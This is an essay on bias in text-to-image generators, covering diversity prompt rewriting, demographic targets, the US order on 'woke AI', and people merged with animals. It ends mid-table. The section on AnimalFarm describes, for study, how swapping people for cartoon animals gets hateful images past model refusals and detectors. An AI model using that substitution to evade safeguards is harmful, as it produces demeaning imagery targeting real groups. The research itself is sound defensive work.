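In prompt rewriting, a language model or a set of rules first checks whether the prompt asks for a person and leaves gender or ancestry unspecified. If so, it adds attributes drawn from a chosen demographic mix, so "a photo of a doctor" might become "a photo of a South Asian woman who is a doctor". The unmodified image model then generates an image from the longer prompt.

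Rewriting prompts is easy to add because it needs no training and works with any model that accepts text. In one such system, described in *Who Defines Fairness?* (Nizam and Davis, 2026), the language model added 300 to 500 milliseconds per new prompt. A company can also undo the change by deleting the instruction.

The first step is the weak point. "A German soldier in 1943" names neither a gender nor an ancestry, so a check for missing words treats it like "a firefighter". But the historical setting determines most of what the soldier prompt leaves out, and a system can distinguish the two prompts only if it knows that history.

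Rewriting also adds a group to the prompt that the user didn't name, which can bring in the model's stereotypes of that group. Nizam and Davis did not test whether the words they added also changed clothing, setting or expression.

### The cost in accuracy

Wan and colleagues measured how diversity instructions affect generated images of historical events. They collected 756 pairs of an event and a type of participant, 600 for race and 156 for gender, and used Wikipedia passages and GPT-4o to label which groups had taken part. Two people checked 130 entries and found about 93 percent of the labels correct. The researchers then asked DALL-E 3 and Stable Diffusion 2.0 for pictures of the participants, with and without an added phrase such as "from diverse racial groups".

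A classifier sorted the faces into seven racial groups. Accuracy is the share of the seven groups whose presence or absence in the image matches whether they took part in the event.

| DALL-E 3, race | Accuracy | Extra groups per image |
| --- | --- | --- |
| No diversity instruction | 64.9% | 1.3 |
| First instruction | 56.6% | 2.0 |
| Second instruction | 56.4% | 2.2 |
| First instruction, with retrieved facts | 68.6% | 1.0 |
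| Second instruction, with retrieved facts | 69.5% | 1.0 |

Diversity instructions lowered DALL-E 3's accuracy by about eight percentage points. Stable Diffusion's fell less, from 63.7 percent to 60.8 and 58.6 percent. But DALL-E 3 was wrong about more than a third of the groups even without the instructions, although the face classifier probably caused some of those errors. Removing a diversity instruction therefore would not make the pictures accurate.

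The paper's headline figure, a 182 percent rise in divergence from the true level of diversity, is larger. It averages increases of 57 percent for race and 307 percent for gender in DALL-E 3. The race figures are safer to use, because the gender increase starts from a very small base and one of the two results behind it matches a Stable Diffusion row in every number, which looks like a copying error.

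In the last two rows of the table, a language model read Wikipedia passages about the event and added the facts to the prompt. Accuracy was then higher than with no diversity instruction at all. Telling the language model to think step by step worked less well, because the model sometimes noted that only men had taken part and then planned how to change that. The retrieval method had an advantage because it searched Wikipedia in the same way the researchers had when they made the answer key. All the prompts were historical, so the test does not show whether the method would still vary the people in a picture of a doctor.

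*Beyond Overcorrection* (Friedrich, Welsch and colleagues, 2025) tested both kinds of prompt, using 20 open descriptions, such as "CEO", and 40 with a fixed gender or race, such as "pope" and "samurai". It measured precision and recall. Precision is the share of depicted groups that fit the prompt, so a model that draws both men and women as popes scores 50 percent for gender. Recall is the share of expected groups that appear, so a model that draws only male CEOs has a recall of 50 percent, even though its precision is 100 percent.

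Most of the nine models had high precision and poor recall, so they seldom added the wrong people but often left people out. Adobe's Firefly had the best recall but made more of the errors that Gemini had become known for. The researchers then tried several corrections on Stable Diffusion 3.5. Adding gender and race at random lowered precision. Having a language model decide which attributes were open and then rewrite the prompt gave the best precision and recall. The test is small, with only 60 descriptions, and some entries are debatable, such as listing "olympic medal winner" under fixed race.

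*FairImagen* (2025), which presents a correction that needs no retraining, shows a similar failure. Both its method and a competing prompt-based method generated more women for roles historically restricted to men, although most of the models tested still generated mostly men.

Facts can settle how to depict a pope, but many historical prompts have no clear answer. *Synthetic History* (2025) compares images of general activities in broad periods with a language model's estimates of the demographics of the time, because no factual baseline covered all of the periods, regions and activities. A rewriting system would face the same problem with a prompt such as "a crowd at a Roman market".

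### Five targets for one doctor

When neither the historical context nor the user's request determines which group to show, someone has to choose the mix of groups. The table applies five possible targets to 100 images for the prompt "a photo of a doctor". The workforce row uses rounded shares that a language model returned for doctors in an example from Nizam and Davis. The figures for the local population and the uncorrected model are invented. The row for the user's choice assumes a user who wants a mix halfway between the workforce shares and equal shares.

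| Target | White | Asian | Black | Other | Distance from the uncorrected images |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Equal shares | 25 | 25 | 25 | 25 | 0.60 |
| Workforce | 55 | 20 | 6 | 19 | 0.30 |
| Local population | 30 | 5 | 60 | 5 | 0.60 |
| User's choice | 40 | 22 | 16 | 22 | 0.45 |
| No intervention | 85 | 10 | 3 | 2 | 0 |

The last column shows total variation distance, which is half the sum of the absolute differences between two sets of shares. It is 0 when the sets are identical and 1 when they don't overlap. The same 100 images are twice as far from equal shares as from the workforce's shares, so an auditor's choice of target can double the measured bias.

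Mucher, Pham and colleagues (2026), in *A Proxy-Based Method for Measuring Racial Disparities in Text-to-Image Generators*, used this distance to compare three models with US census data. Stable Diffusion 3.5 Large Turbo was furthest from the census, at 0.45 on average, while Google's Imagen 4 Fast and Flux Schnell were both at 0.31. Stable Diffusion's distance was partly due to the many Asian people it drew. Asian people make up a much larger share of the world's population than of the US population, so the ranking might change against a global target.

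Equal shares make every listed group visible and require no statistics. A group that was excluded from a job in the past also appears as often as any other listed group. But the result depends on which groups are listed. With seven groups instead of four, each would get about 14 images instead of 25, even though the population of doctors is the same.

The best argument for matching workforce shares is that the images then don't mislead anyone about who does the job now, and experiments with image search suggest that people's estimates follow the pictures they see. But the figures must come from a particular country and year, and they reflect the effects of past barriers. Mucher and colleagues note that 5 percent of US lawyers are Black and ask whether a model should reproduce that share or show a more equal future.

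Matching local demographics lets patients or pupils see professionals who look like the people around them, which a school district might want for its teaching materials. But the system would need to know where the user is, and a national leaflet has no single locality. Demographic targets also carry a legal risk in the United States. The Supreme Court has called racial balancing "patently unconstitutional" in a university admissions case, and Mucher and colleagues argue that a public body requiring AI companies to meet demographic targets might be compelling speech. They think that measuring a model's demographic mix and publishing the result is legally safer.

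A company setting a default can't know what each picture is for, but the user does. The user may want a compromise, or only Black doctors for a campaign aimed at Black patients. Letting users set the target would also let them exclude a group altogether, as Nizam and Davis acknowledge. Most people who type "a photo of a doctor" will never state a target, so the company still needs a default for them.

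Leaving the model alone avoids hidden edits, and a user who dislikes the result can add a few words to the prompt. People who object to companies overriding their customers would naturally favor this approach. Popular AI collected several such complaints. One developer asked for a child named Kate cooking with friends and reported that the rewritten prompt assigned the children Caucasian, Hispanic, South Asian, Black and Middle Eastern identities. Another user, making a storyboard, found that a character's ethnicity changed from one picture to the next.

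The usual reply is that an uncorrected model also imposes a mix. Nobody chose to make 85 of every 100 doctors white, but the training captions, filters and guidance scale produced that result, and the user did not see those either. I can't rebut this argument as it applies to the default. But it doesn't address the storyboard complaint, because that user needed the system to depict a particular person. Showing users the rewritten prompt and letting them reject it would resolve most of the objection while keeping the correction.

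### What current products do

According to Popular AI, OpenAI acknowledged in its March 2025 system card for ChatGPT image generation that the model's demographic choices might not suit a particular culture or region. OpenAI aimed to show a broader range of people than the most common demographics alone, and said the model should follow users' explicit preferences. OpenAI's API still revises image prompts automatically, but it returns the new text in a field called "revised_prompt", so developers can check what changed.

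Mucher and colleagues audited a later Google model, Imagen 4 Fast, and their results show no sign of the 2024 overcorrection. They generated 100 images for each of 150 prompts based on occupations, places and surnames. Another Google model labeled the images and classified only 172 of the 15,000 as showing Black people. For every prompt where the census share of Black people was above 5 percent, the share in the images was lower. The labels matched those of human annotators fairly well overall but poorly for Hispanic people. Imagen 4 Fast is a cheap, quick version of Imagen 4, so the result may not hold for the Gemini app.

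### Newer prompt-level methods

In April 2026, Nizam and Davis built a system that lets the user see and change the target. A language model looks up demographic shares for the occupation, reports its sources and confidence, and writes one prompt per group. The system then divides the images among those prompts, so with 50 images and four equal groups, each group gets 12 or 13. If the language model finds no reliable figures, as with "a smiling person", the system aims for equal shares of six skin types.

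The researchers tested 30 occupations on a version of Stable Diffusion called Realistic Vision. When the target was equal shares of light, medium and dark skin, the two darkest skin types rose from under 2 percent to 30 percent of images of high-status jobs. Across all the jobs, the sum of the squared differences between the actual shares and equal shares fell from 0.129 to 0.030.

Two earlier methods left more skew than no correction did, with errors of 0.378 and 0.335. One of them, EntiGen, produced dark skin in 77 to 93 percent of images, depending on the job's status. Nizam and Davis suggest that captions rarely mention light skin, so asking for it has little effect, while asking for dark skin has a strong effect. Their own system sets targets by race but measures skin tone, so their results can show that the mix moved in the intended direction, but not that it matched a racial target.

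*KG-FairDiff* (June 2026) uses a collection of about 1,200 facts about stereotypes and cultures to rewrite prompts. The software retrieves the five most relevant facts, and GPT-4o uses them to rewrite the prompt. GPT-4o then scores the new version for bias, and a separate check compares its meaning with the original. If either result is too low, the software tries again, up to five times. The test covered 50 occupations, and the table gives the effective number of racial groups, which is 1 when every face belongs to one group and 7 when seven groups are equally common.

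| Model | Original prompts | Rewritten prompts |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Qwen-VL-2512 | 1.56 | 2.82 |
| SD 3.5 Large | 2.21 | 2.63 |
| Zimage | 2.82 | 2.88 |
| SD Lightning | 3.38 | 3.92 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 3.55 | 3.28 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 3.73 | 3.19 |
| GPT-Image-1 | 3.97 | 3.52 |

Racial balance improved in the first four models and worsened in the three from Google and OpenAI. (The paper also lists GPT-5-image, but its numbers are identical to those for GPT-Image-1.) The paper's explanation for the decline is that built-in diversity measures may conflict with the rewritten prompt. Another possibility is that a rewritten prompt can describe one particular person, such as a middle-aged man, and a model that follows instructions well would then draw that person ten times. Dividing the images among several prompts avoids this problem.

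### The US order on "woke AI"

President Trump's executive order *Preventing Woke AI in the Federal Government* (Federal Register, 2025), signed on July 23, 2025, cites a "major AI model" that changed the race or sex of the Pope, the Founding Fathers and Vikings. The order names no company, but TechRepublic's *Trump Exec Order Mandates No 'Woke' AI in Government* connects the passage with Gemini and Meta's Imagine. The order attributes the images to training that put diversity requirements ahead of accuracy, while Raghavan said that Google had failed to allow for exceptions and had not wanted inaccurate historical images.

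The order requires federal agencies to buy only language models that meet two principles. Models must be truthful when users seek facts, including about history, and developers must not deliberately build in partisan or ideological judgments unless the user prompted them or can readily see them. A vendor can meet this second principle by disclosing the system prompt or similar documents, so a hidden instruction to vary people's ancestry would be harder to defend than a published one. Neither principle specifies what demographic mix a model should produce for "a photo of a doctor".

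The order opens with an example about images, but its binding rules cover language models. *Increasing Public Trust in Artificial Intelligence Through Unbiased AI Principles* (Vought, 2025), the guidance for agencies, applies only in part to image generators, for which agencies must use it "where practicable" to decide which documents to request. The rules might still affect image tools indirectly, since a language model often rewrites the prompt.

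Agencies had until March 11, 2026, to update their purchasing policies. The General Services Administration, which handles much of the government's buying, then drafted a standard contract clause. The revised draft requires contractors to ensure that a language model is "developed and monitored" in line with the principles, according to Crowell & Moring's *GSA Issues Proposed AI Contract Clause, Seeks Feedback* (2026). On August 3, the privacy group EPIC (2026) and three other organizations asked the agency to remove that requirement because the principles were poorly defined.

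## People merged with animals and objects

Given the prompt "a woman with a hippopotamus", an early research version of Emu, Meta's image model, generated a hippopotamus with human features. The model may have been unable to keep two separately named things apart, in which case it should make similar mistakes with a bear and a suitcase. Or it may have learned this insult from web pages that compare women's bodies to large animals. Rewriting a prompt fills in details that the user left open, but this prompt already names everything that should appear.

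Epstein and colleagues conjecture that problematic associations will become rarer as models follow prompts more faithfully, which includes drawing every object named and understanding words such as "with", "and" and "next to". They note that pairs like a woman and an elephant may be scarce in the training data, leaving a model few examples to learn from. They also expect some associations to persist, because a model that already links a group with a negative concept could still produce that link. Developers would then have to generate pictures of the pair and fine-tune the model on the good ones.

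One of their results favours composition as the explanation. Of the three pairs they tested, Emu failed most often on an aromantic person and a sheep. This is the only pair for which they cite no history of the insult being aimed at that group in particular. But three prompts is a very small sample, the failures included images with the person or animal missing, and Emu may not have learned the word "aromantic".

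### How two things become one

These errors can start in the text encoder, which turns each token (a word or part of a word) into a list of numbers. To draw "a yellow bowl and a blue cat" correctly, the model has to link "blue" to the cat. *Attend-and-Excite* (Chefer, Alaluf and colleagues, 2023), an early attempt to repair such errors, describes the encoder as passing information from "blue" to "cat". *Follow the Flow* (Kaplan, Toker and colleagues, 2025) tested how much of this happens by encoding a full prompt, keeping the numbers for one word or phrase, replacing the rest with blank padding and generating an image from the result. For "a green dog", the image generated from the numbers for "dog" showed no trace of green. The image network therefore has to infer which region the colour belongs to, and it can assign the colour to the wrong one.

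An encoder can also mix up the items in a prompt themselves, though it seldom does. Kaplan and colleagues examined 15,950 pairs of items that shared a prompt. In about 11 percent of pairs, a picture generated from one item's encoding contained the other item, which did not appear when they encoded the first item alone. Many of these cases are harmless, since context is supposed to affect meaning. The misreadings typically involved words with two senses, as when a zebra near a bus station became a zebra crossing.

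"Vegetable" also has two senses, one of which is an insult to disabled people. In Meta's prompt "A person using a wheelchair and a vegetable", the word "wheelchair" could in principle shift the encoding of "vegetable" towards the insult. This is only a guess, because Kaplan and colleagues took their prompts from general benchmarks. If it does happen, the model would be reproducing a learned insult through an ordinary encoding error.

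Next, cross-attention brings in the prompt. It divides the developing image into patches, gives each patch a score *s* for every token, and turns the scores into weights that add up to one:

weight of a token = exp(*s* for that token) ÷ sum of exp(*s*) over all tokens

The patch then receives a weighted average of the tokens' features. If a patch where the woman's face is forming scores 2.0 for "woman" and 1.6 for "hippopotamus", and the other words have almost no weight, the weights are about 60 and 40 percent, so the face receives a large share of hippopotamus features. If the score for "hippopotamus" were −2.0, its weight would be under 2 percent. According to *MIFO* (2025), close scores are common because tokens with related meanings have similar representations in this layer, so a patch that matches one tends to match the other. If so, a woman should merge more easily with an animal,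 which also has eyes, a mouth and skin, than with a suitcase.

Self-attention can then make a small leak much worse. *SPDiffusion* (2024) explains how SDXL gave a bear mouse-like ears. The bear's region had absorbed some of the word "mouse", so self-attention matched it to the nearby mouse and copied features from the mouse's ears. When the researchers blocked "mouse" from the bear's region, the bear kept its own ears.

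This kind of leakage produces hybrids, such as a parrot with a monkey's feet in *CoCoNO* (2024). *CoCoNO* distinguishes this leakage from neglect, where the model matches two words to the same shape and only one subject appears. In its example of neglect, the model matched both "elephant" and "giraffe" to the only animal-shaped region in the image.

Merging is worst for rare pairs, probably because training corrects the network only on the pictures in its training data. Thousands of photographs of people with dogs help correct a network that gives a person a dog's muzzle, but there are few photographs of women beside hippopotamuses, so that error goes largely uncorrected. Chefer and colleagues saw a milder version of the problem when they asked for an elephant with a sombrero. Their method got both into the picture, but the results could look more like paintings than photographs. They attribute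 this to the combination lying outside what Stable Diffusion had learned about real images.

### Repairs and benchmarks since 2023

*Attend-and-Excite* works during generation and needs no retraining. In the first 25 of 50 denoising steps, the software finds the subject whose strongest patch has the lowest weight and nudges the latent to raise that weight. Sixty-five people compared its images with those from plain Stable Diffusion and two other methods. For prompts with two animals, they chose *Attend-and-Excite* 91 percent of the time and plain Stable Diffusion 2 percent.

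However, the method mainly targets missing subjects, and a hybrid can meet much of its objective. Each subject needs only one strongly weighted area, so a snout on a woman's face might be enough for "hippopotamus". Chefer and colleagues smoothed the weights across neighbouring patches partly to keep a stray shape resembling a body part from counting as a whole animal.

Chefer and colleagues also found that the CLIP score can miss conflation. An image of a car shaped like a bird can score well for both "a car" and "a bird", so a developer who relied on CLIP alone could easily pass a picture of a woman with a hippopotamus's head. For the same reason, Composable Diffusion, a competing method that often put a dog's face on a cat's body, did fairly well on some groups of prompts. The researchers then used a separate model to caption the images and compared the captions with the prompts. On two-animal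 prompts, Composable Diffusion scored 0.692 on this measure, below plain Stable Diffusion at 0.767 and *Attend-and-Excite* at 0.806.

By 2026, simple composition was no longer a useful test of strong models. GenEval, a 2023 benchmark, uses 553 prompts to check features such as colour, number and position. *EPIC* (2026), a paper on steering composition during generation, calls it "substantially saturated" and found its automatic grader unreliable. When GPT-5.5 re-examined 227 images that the grader had failed, it judged 190 correct. GenEval's harder replacement, GenEval 2, has 800 prompts at eight levels of complexity, according to *UniEvo-VL* (2026).

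Leakage still occurs, however. *The Attention Triangle in Audio-Video Models* (September 2026) reports that features "routinely bleed between entities" because nothing in attention reserves a region for one word. In models that generate sound and video together, features also leak between the two.

A developer can't tell from any of this whether merging happens more often to some people than to others. *Benchmarking Frontier Text-to-Image Models on Image-Description Prompts* (2026) reviews the available tests, including FineGRAIN, which sorts failures into 27 categories, and HEIM, which evaluates prompt fit, toxicity and bias separately. A hybrid that appears mainly when the prompt mentions women is both a composition error and a bias, and an average over hundreds of unrelated prompts could hide both.

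### A control

A researcher could separate the two explanations by keeping the animal fixed and changing what stands next to it. Using a second animal that is equally rare in photographs but has no history as an insult, perhaps a tapir, would show whether the hippopotamus itself matters.

| Prompt | If composition alone fails | If the model has learned the insult |
| --- | --- | --- |
| "A woman with a hippopotamus" | Merges often | Merges often |
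| "A man with a hippopotamus" | Merges about as often | Merges less |
| "A woman with a tapir" | Merges about as often | Merges less |
| "A suitcase with a hippopotamus" | Merges too, perhaps less | Merges rarely |

Suppose, for illustration, that the hippopotamus merges with women in 25 percent of images and with men in 12 percent, while the tapir merges with women in 14 percent and with men in 11 percent. The part specific to the insult is (25 − 12) − (14 − 11) = 10 percentage points. The subtraction removes any general tendency to merge women with animals or to make hippopotamuses look human. The second tendency is quite likely, since cartoons and children's books often show hippopotamuses in clothes. At these rates, a researcher would need about 400 images per prompt for an 80 percent chance of detecting the effect.

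Even then, the data could be misleading. If the web has more photographs of men with hippopotamuses than of women with them, perhaps because most of the zookeepers and hunters pictured are men, a model would merge women with the animals more often for lack of examples. Counting captions in LAION-400M would help check this.

Epstein and colleagues report no comparison of this kind. Chefer and colleagues tested 276 pairs, but only of animals and objects. Both causes might also contribute, because a learned association could make the attention layers respond more similarly to "woman" and "hippopotamus" and so increase the leakage. The control would then measure how much of the merging depends on the group. A developer needs to know this before deciding whether better prompt-following will be enough.

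### Why a hybrid harms whatever caused it

If a model gives a Black man the features of an ape, the image repeats an old racist insult, because viewers see only the image and not the attention weights that produced it. This is true even if the model makes the same kind of error with animals, such as giving a bear the ears of a mouse.

*Not Yet Human* (Goff, Eberhardt and colleagues, 2008) traces the comparison of Black people to apes to early European seafarers' accounts of Africa. Later theorists of race placed people of African descent between apes and white people on an evolutionary scale, and used this ranking to support claims that Black people were lazy, aggressive and in need of control. In the nineteenth and early twentieth centuries, the ape image was among the most popular depictions of Black people. Such imagery is still in use, and *Dismissals for Social Media Hate Speech in South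 Africa* found disparaging animal metaphors or images in 28 of 120 decisions about such dismissals.

Goff and colleagues tested whether the association persists in people who would never state it, and whether it affects their judgements. In the first of six studies, 121 male students saw photographs of Black faces, White faces or a meaningless pattern for 30 milliseconds each, too briefly to notice. They then watched blurred drawings of animals become clearer over 41 frames and pressed a key when they recognised the animal. Students who had seen Black faces recognised apes after about 20 frames on average, compared with 23 for the pattern and 26 for White faces. The faces made no such difference for other animals. White and non-White students showed the same effect, and their scores on a racial prejudice scale did not predict it.

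Two further studies reversed the order, first showing White students drawings of apes that they did not notice. The students' attention then went to a Black face rather than to a White or an Asian one. In the fourth study, students paired typically Black names faster with words for apes than with words for big cats, even though they rated big cats as more violent and more African. Only 9 percent said they knew of a stereotype likening Black people to apes, compared with 94 percent for the stereotype that Black people are violent.

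In the fifth study, the most relevant to harm, 115 White male students were subliminally shown words for either apes or big cats. They then watched a video of police beating a suspect whom they believed to be Black or White, and rated how justified the violence was on a seven-point scale. When they believed the suspect was Black, the average rating was 3.88 after ape words and 2.90 after big-cat words. When they believed the suspect was White, the difference was small and not statistically significant.

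In the last study, the researchers counted 35 ape-related words in newspaper coverage of 153 Philadelphia defendants who faced a possible death sentence. Coverage of Black defendants averaged 8.5 such words, and coverage of White defendants averaged 2.2. Among Black defendants, coverage of those sentenced to death averaged 12.7 and coverage of those spared averaged 6.2, after the researchers adjusted for the severity of the crime and other factors. This is the weakest of the six studies because only 15 defendants were White and the list includes "hunt", "net", "trap" and "tail", which a reporter might use to describe a police search.

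The laboratory results have limits too. All the participants were male students, only seven identified as Black, and each student in the two attention studies completed a single trial. Small experiments like these tend to overstate effects. According to *Disrupting Racial Dehumanization As a Root Cause of Youth Violence*, a later study by Goff and colleagues (2014), which included police officers, found that students and officers overestimated the ages of Black children. None of this research used generated images, so it doesn't show how much a hybrid changes anyone's views. But it suggests that a hybrid may affect even viewers who don't know the insult or don't believe it.

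### When the user asks for it

A model merging people with animals or objects by accident is different from a user requesting a demeaning picture. In *AnimalFarm*, Chu, Leng and colleagues (2026) studied hateful requests in which cartoon-like characters stand in for people. Such pictures already circulate widely. One of their examples, a TikTok image that used a gorilla to mock Black women, reached 3.9 million views before it was removed.

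The researchers began with 35 scenes from an online forum and 30 images from Wikimedia Commons, all of which two reviewers had independently judged hateful. They asked image generators to draw or edit these scenes with a cat, rabbit, fox, pig or Labubu (a toy character) in place of the people. They tested eight models on text requests, seven on editing requests and three on two-part conversations. The models returned images for 92.1 percent of the 14,250 scheduled queries, and annotators judged 95.9 percent of those images hateful. The other 7.9 percent of queries include follow-up requests that the researchers skipped after the first part had failed, so not all of them were refusals.

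OpenAI's GPT Image 2 returned images for 66.6 percent of the text requests, the lowest rate. Annotators judged all of those images hateful, so any protection came only from the requests for which the model returned no image.

The queries all derive from 65 scenes, so these rates are less general than the large number of queries makes them look. The annotators had also seen the original versions with people, so some may have noticed a meaning that someone who saw only the new image would miss, although the rules required recognisable hateful cues in the new image itself and annotators agreed on 96 percent of images.

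Automatic detectors missed many of the pictures. On 4,370 of the hateful images, GPT-5.5 caught the most, at 73.9 percent, followed by Gemini 3.1 Flash at 67.7 percent. LlavaGuard, a model built for safety screening, caught 28 percent. In one matched pair, the classifier Q16 gave a caricature of a person a hate score of 0.734 and the same scene with a cat 0.342. Chu and colleagues suggest that such detectors rely on human faces and overlook the same stereotype when the figure is an animal.

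These figures measure compliance with hateful requests, not how often a model merges people and animals unprompted. Progress on one problem can worsen the other. A model that follows prompts more closely should draw the woman and the hippopotamus as separate figures, but it should also draw a hateful scene more exactly. Some models in the test had not learned what Labubu is and drew a Labrador or a human figure instead, an error that better prompt-following would correct.

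Detectors built for one of the two problems may not work on the other either. In Chu and colleagues' most accurate method without extra training, one model describes the image, another rewrites the description with people in place of the animals, and a third judges the result. The method caught 92.7 percent of hateful images in a test set and wrongly flagged only 3 of 3,650 harmless ones. It works because the hateful part of these images is the scene, which stays in the rewritten description. In an accidental hybrid of a Black man and an ape, the animal features are the insult, so rewriting the description to show an ordinary man would remove what the method needs to detect.

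## Meta's fine-tuning with two rounds of human review

Epstein and colleagues tried to stop Emu from merging people with animals and objects by training it on good pictures of the same pairs. Such pictures are scarce, so they generated new ones and kept only those that passed two human reviews, one for problematic associations and one for visual quality. They call the method T-HITL, short for "twice-human-in-the-loop".

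In 2022, Meta formed a team to study what causes problematic demographic associations in its systems, according to *An Update on Meta's Civil Rights Progress* by Austin (2023), its vice president for civil rights. *Survey of Bias In Text-to-Image Generation* (2024) found that most studies that trained image models on human preferences did so to make images look better or match the prompt more closely, and that few did so to reduce social bias.

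### Emu and its 2,000 photographs

To build Emu, Dai, Hou and colleagues (*Emu*, 2023) trained a model on 1.1 billion image-text pairs and then fine-tuned it on 2,000 very good photographs, a step they call quality-tuning. They reasoned that the model could already produce beautiful images, but not consistently, and that a small set of excellent examples would restrict its output to images of that quality.

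Automatic filters first reduced billions of images to 200,000. They removed offensive content, images covered in text and images that matched their captions poorly, and they also used signals such as the number of likes. Trained generalists then cut the 200,000 images to 20,000. From these, photography specialists kept the best 2,000 photographs, judging composition, lighting, colour and background, and whether each picture was among the best they had ever seen of its subject.

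Five annotators then compared each pair of images, one made before quality-tuning and one after, without seeing the prompt. They preferred the tuned model's image 82.9 percent of the time on a standard set of 1,600 prompts and 91.2 percent on 2,100 prompts based on real requests. The tuned model's images also fitted their prompts better, perhaps because people had written the captions for the 2,000 tuning photographs by hand. Tuning on only 100 photographs produced most of the gain in visual appeal. Against SDXL, the model won 24.8 percent of comparisons without quality-tuning, 60.3 percent after tuning on 100 photographs and 67 percent after tuning on 2,000.

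T-HITL also relies on a few examples being able to change a large model. But quality-tuning alone was unlikely to fix the hippopotamus problem. Dai and colleagues warn that problems from pretraining may persist, such as trouble with objects the model never learned well, and 2,000 outstanding photographs are unlikely to include a woman beside a hippopotamus. Emu's quality-tuning also set a high standard for later training images, because any that looked worse than the photographs could undo part of the improvement.

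### Generating the missing pictures

To get training images, Epstein and colleagues had a language model write longer prompts that give the person and the animal different colours, clothes and activities, because the short prompt "A woman with a hippopotamus" causes the fault. Their sample instructions list ears and tails as features to keep apart, and give the example of a human singing in a yellow shirt while an animal sleeps. In another example, a woman plays the piano in a concert hall and the hippo is "in the meadow without clothes".

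These details make it easier for the image model to draw two separate bodies, and they add variety to the training images. If every training image showed a woman in a red dress to the left of a hippopotamus, Emu might learn only that scene and still merge the woman and the hippopotamus in others.

An image model without built-in guardrails then produced 10 to 15 images for each prompt, which made it more likely that at least one would be usable. If each image had a 20 percent chance of being usable, the chance of getting at least one usable image would be 89 percent with 10 images and 96 percent with 15.

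In the first review, annotators rejected images that merged human features with those of an animal, food or object. Training on these hybrids would reinforce the fault that fine-tuning was meant to correct. Annotators also rejected images that left out something from the prompt, such as an image of a woman alone when the prompt also included a hippopotamus. Such an image isn't demeaning, but using it would train Emu to avoid hybrids by omitting part of the prompt.

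This work exposes annotators to many demeaning pictures. Epstein and colleagues recommend offering mental health support to those who see such material repeatedly.

### Why the images need a second review

A generated image can keep the woman and the hippopotamus apart and still have harsh colours, flat lighting or smudged lines. Training on such images reinforces those flaws, so Epstein and colleagues expected some loss of quality compared with training on good photographs.

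An earlier experiment shows how large the loss can be. Lee, Liu and colleagues (2023), in *Aligning Text-to-Image Models using Human Feedback*, had people mark about 27,000 images from Stable Diffusion 1.5 as good or bad matches for their prompts. They trained a reward model on these labels and used its scores to weight the images in fine-tuning. Fine-tuned on only the human-labelled images, the model followed prompts better, but its FID worsened from 13.97 to 26.59. Adding more generated images lowered it to 21.02, and adding real images from the web lowered it to 16.76.

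Lee and colleagues also noticed oversaturated colours and less variety in some results. One of their explanations is that they had asked people mainly how well images matched the prompt, so the labels did not penalise ugly images. T-HITL addresses this with its second review, in which annotators take the images that passed the first and keep only those that meet a standard for qualities such as colour, line, lighting, background, composition and sharpness.

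*Stabilizing Self-Consuming Diffusion Models with Latent Space Filtering* (2025) supports the idea, reporting better and more stable image quality when software removes unrealistic generated images before retraining. *Self-Consuming Generative Models with Adversarially Curated Data* (2025) notes that human selection also steers a model towards what the selectors like. Any bias in the annotators' taste can therefore enter the model.

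The damage grows when a model trains repeatedly on its own output. In *Model Collapse in the Self-Consuming Chain of Diffusion Finetuning*, Yoon, Hu and colleagues (2024) fine-tuned Stable Diffusion 1.5 on generated images, used the fine-tuned model to generate the next training set, and repeated this for six rounds. Quality began to fall in the third round, and after two or three more the images were unrecognizable. A high guidance scale produced saturated colours and repeated patterns, while a low one produced blurry images. Even with 90 percent real images in each training set, FID roughly doubled over the six rounds.

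Epstein and colleagues describe T-HITL with only one round of fine-tuning, so nothing this severe should happen. A company that corrected several associations in turn, each time fine-tuning on images from its latest tuned model, would come closer to the conditions in Yoon and colleagues' experiment.

### Shorter prompts for training

Before fine-tuning, Epstein and colleagues replaced the long prompts with short ones that name little more than the person and the animal. In their hypothetical example, they replace prompts about the woman at the piano and another woman reading in a library with prompts such as "A woman seated across a hippopotamus".

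They give two reasons for doing this before training. First, the image model may have left out part of a long prompt, such as the piano, and training on that mismatch would teach it to follow prompts less closely. Second, the training is meant to keep the woman and the hippopotamus separate, and the piano is irrelevant to that.

The change probably also matters because most users will type short prompts, which often fail to produce the good images that long prompts do. Pairing those images with short prompts teaches the model to produce them without the extra words. Meta's *Building Generative AI Responsibly*, a guide from September 2023, describes a similar technique for language models called context distillation. Developers add an instruction that makes the answers safer, then fine-tune the model on those answers.

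However, a shorter prompt describes less of the picture. If many of the training images showed libraries, Emu could learn to put women with hippopotamuses in libraries. The language model's varied scenes reduce this risk.

Epstein and colleagues say they shortened the prompts after the two reviews, but they also say that this sped up annotation because reviewers had less text to check. Both can be true only if they shortened at least some prompts before the reviews ended.

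For the final training, they say that any method of fine-tuning a diffusion model will work. They don't report how many images they used or how long they trained, which matters a great deal with a small set. Dai and colleagues trained for at most 15,000 steps of 64 images each, which is 480 passes over the 2,000 photographs. They stopped while the training error was still falling because longer training would have made the model worse at other subjects. With 20 images, the same schedule would mean 48,000 passes, so a team with a small set would have to stop much earlier.

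### A hypothetical yield

Epstein and colleagues say that only a very small percentage of the images of a person and a sheep passed both reviews, but they don't give the pass rates. If, for example, a team generated 1,000 images, and 20 percent passed the first review and 10 percent of those passed the second, 200 images would remain after the first review and 20 after the second.

The rates above are invented but plausible. In a related Meta project, *Text-to-Sticker* (Sinha, Sun and colleagues, 2023), reviewers checked generated stickers for visual quality and fit with the prompt. They passed 20 percent of those showing human emotions and 24 percent of those showing actions. Emu's specialists kept 10 percent of the photographs that the generalists had selected.

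At 10 to 15 images per prompt, the team would need 67 to 100 prompts to end up with 20 training images. To end up with 100, the smallest set that Dai and colleagues tested, it would need to generate 5,000 images from about 330 to 500 prompts. The method needs a language model because it would be tedious to write by hand that many different scenes with a woman and a hippopotamus.

The reviews also take a lot of work because reviewers decide on each image by majority vote in both rounds. With three people per image, the team would collect 3,000 judgements in the first round and 600 in the second, or 180 for every image it kept. Checking for conflation first cuts the number of images the aesthetic reviewers see from 1,000 to 200, which saves money if they are specialists. Sinha and colleagues found that ordinary raters judged visual quality and fit with the prompt well but were unreliable on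 the finer points of style, so the researchers used design experts for those.

Majority votes reduce mistakes. If 800 of the 1,000 images are faulty and each reviewer misses one in ten of those, a single reviewer would let 80 through. A majority vote of three reviewers would let through about 22, assuming their mistakes are independent. Voting helps much less with faults that most reviewers fail to recognize, such as a demeaning pose.

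### Results on three prompts

Epstein and colleagues generated several images for each of three prompts before and after fine-tuning, and annotators counted the images with conflation or a missing entity.

| Prompt | Before | After |
| --- | --- | --- |
| "A woman with a hippopotamus" | 25% | 0% |
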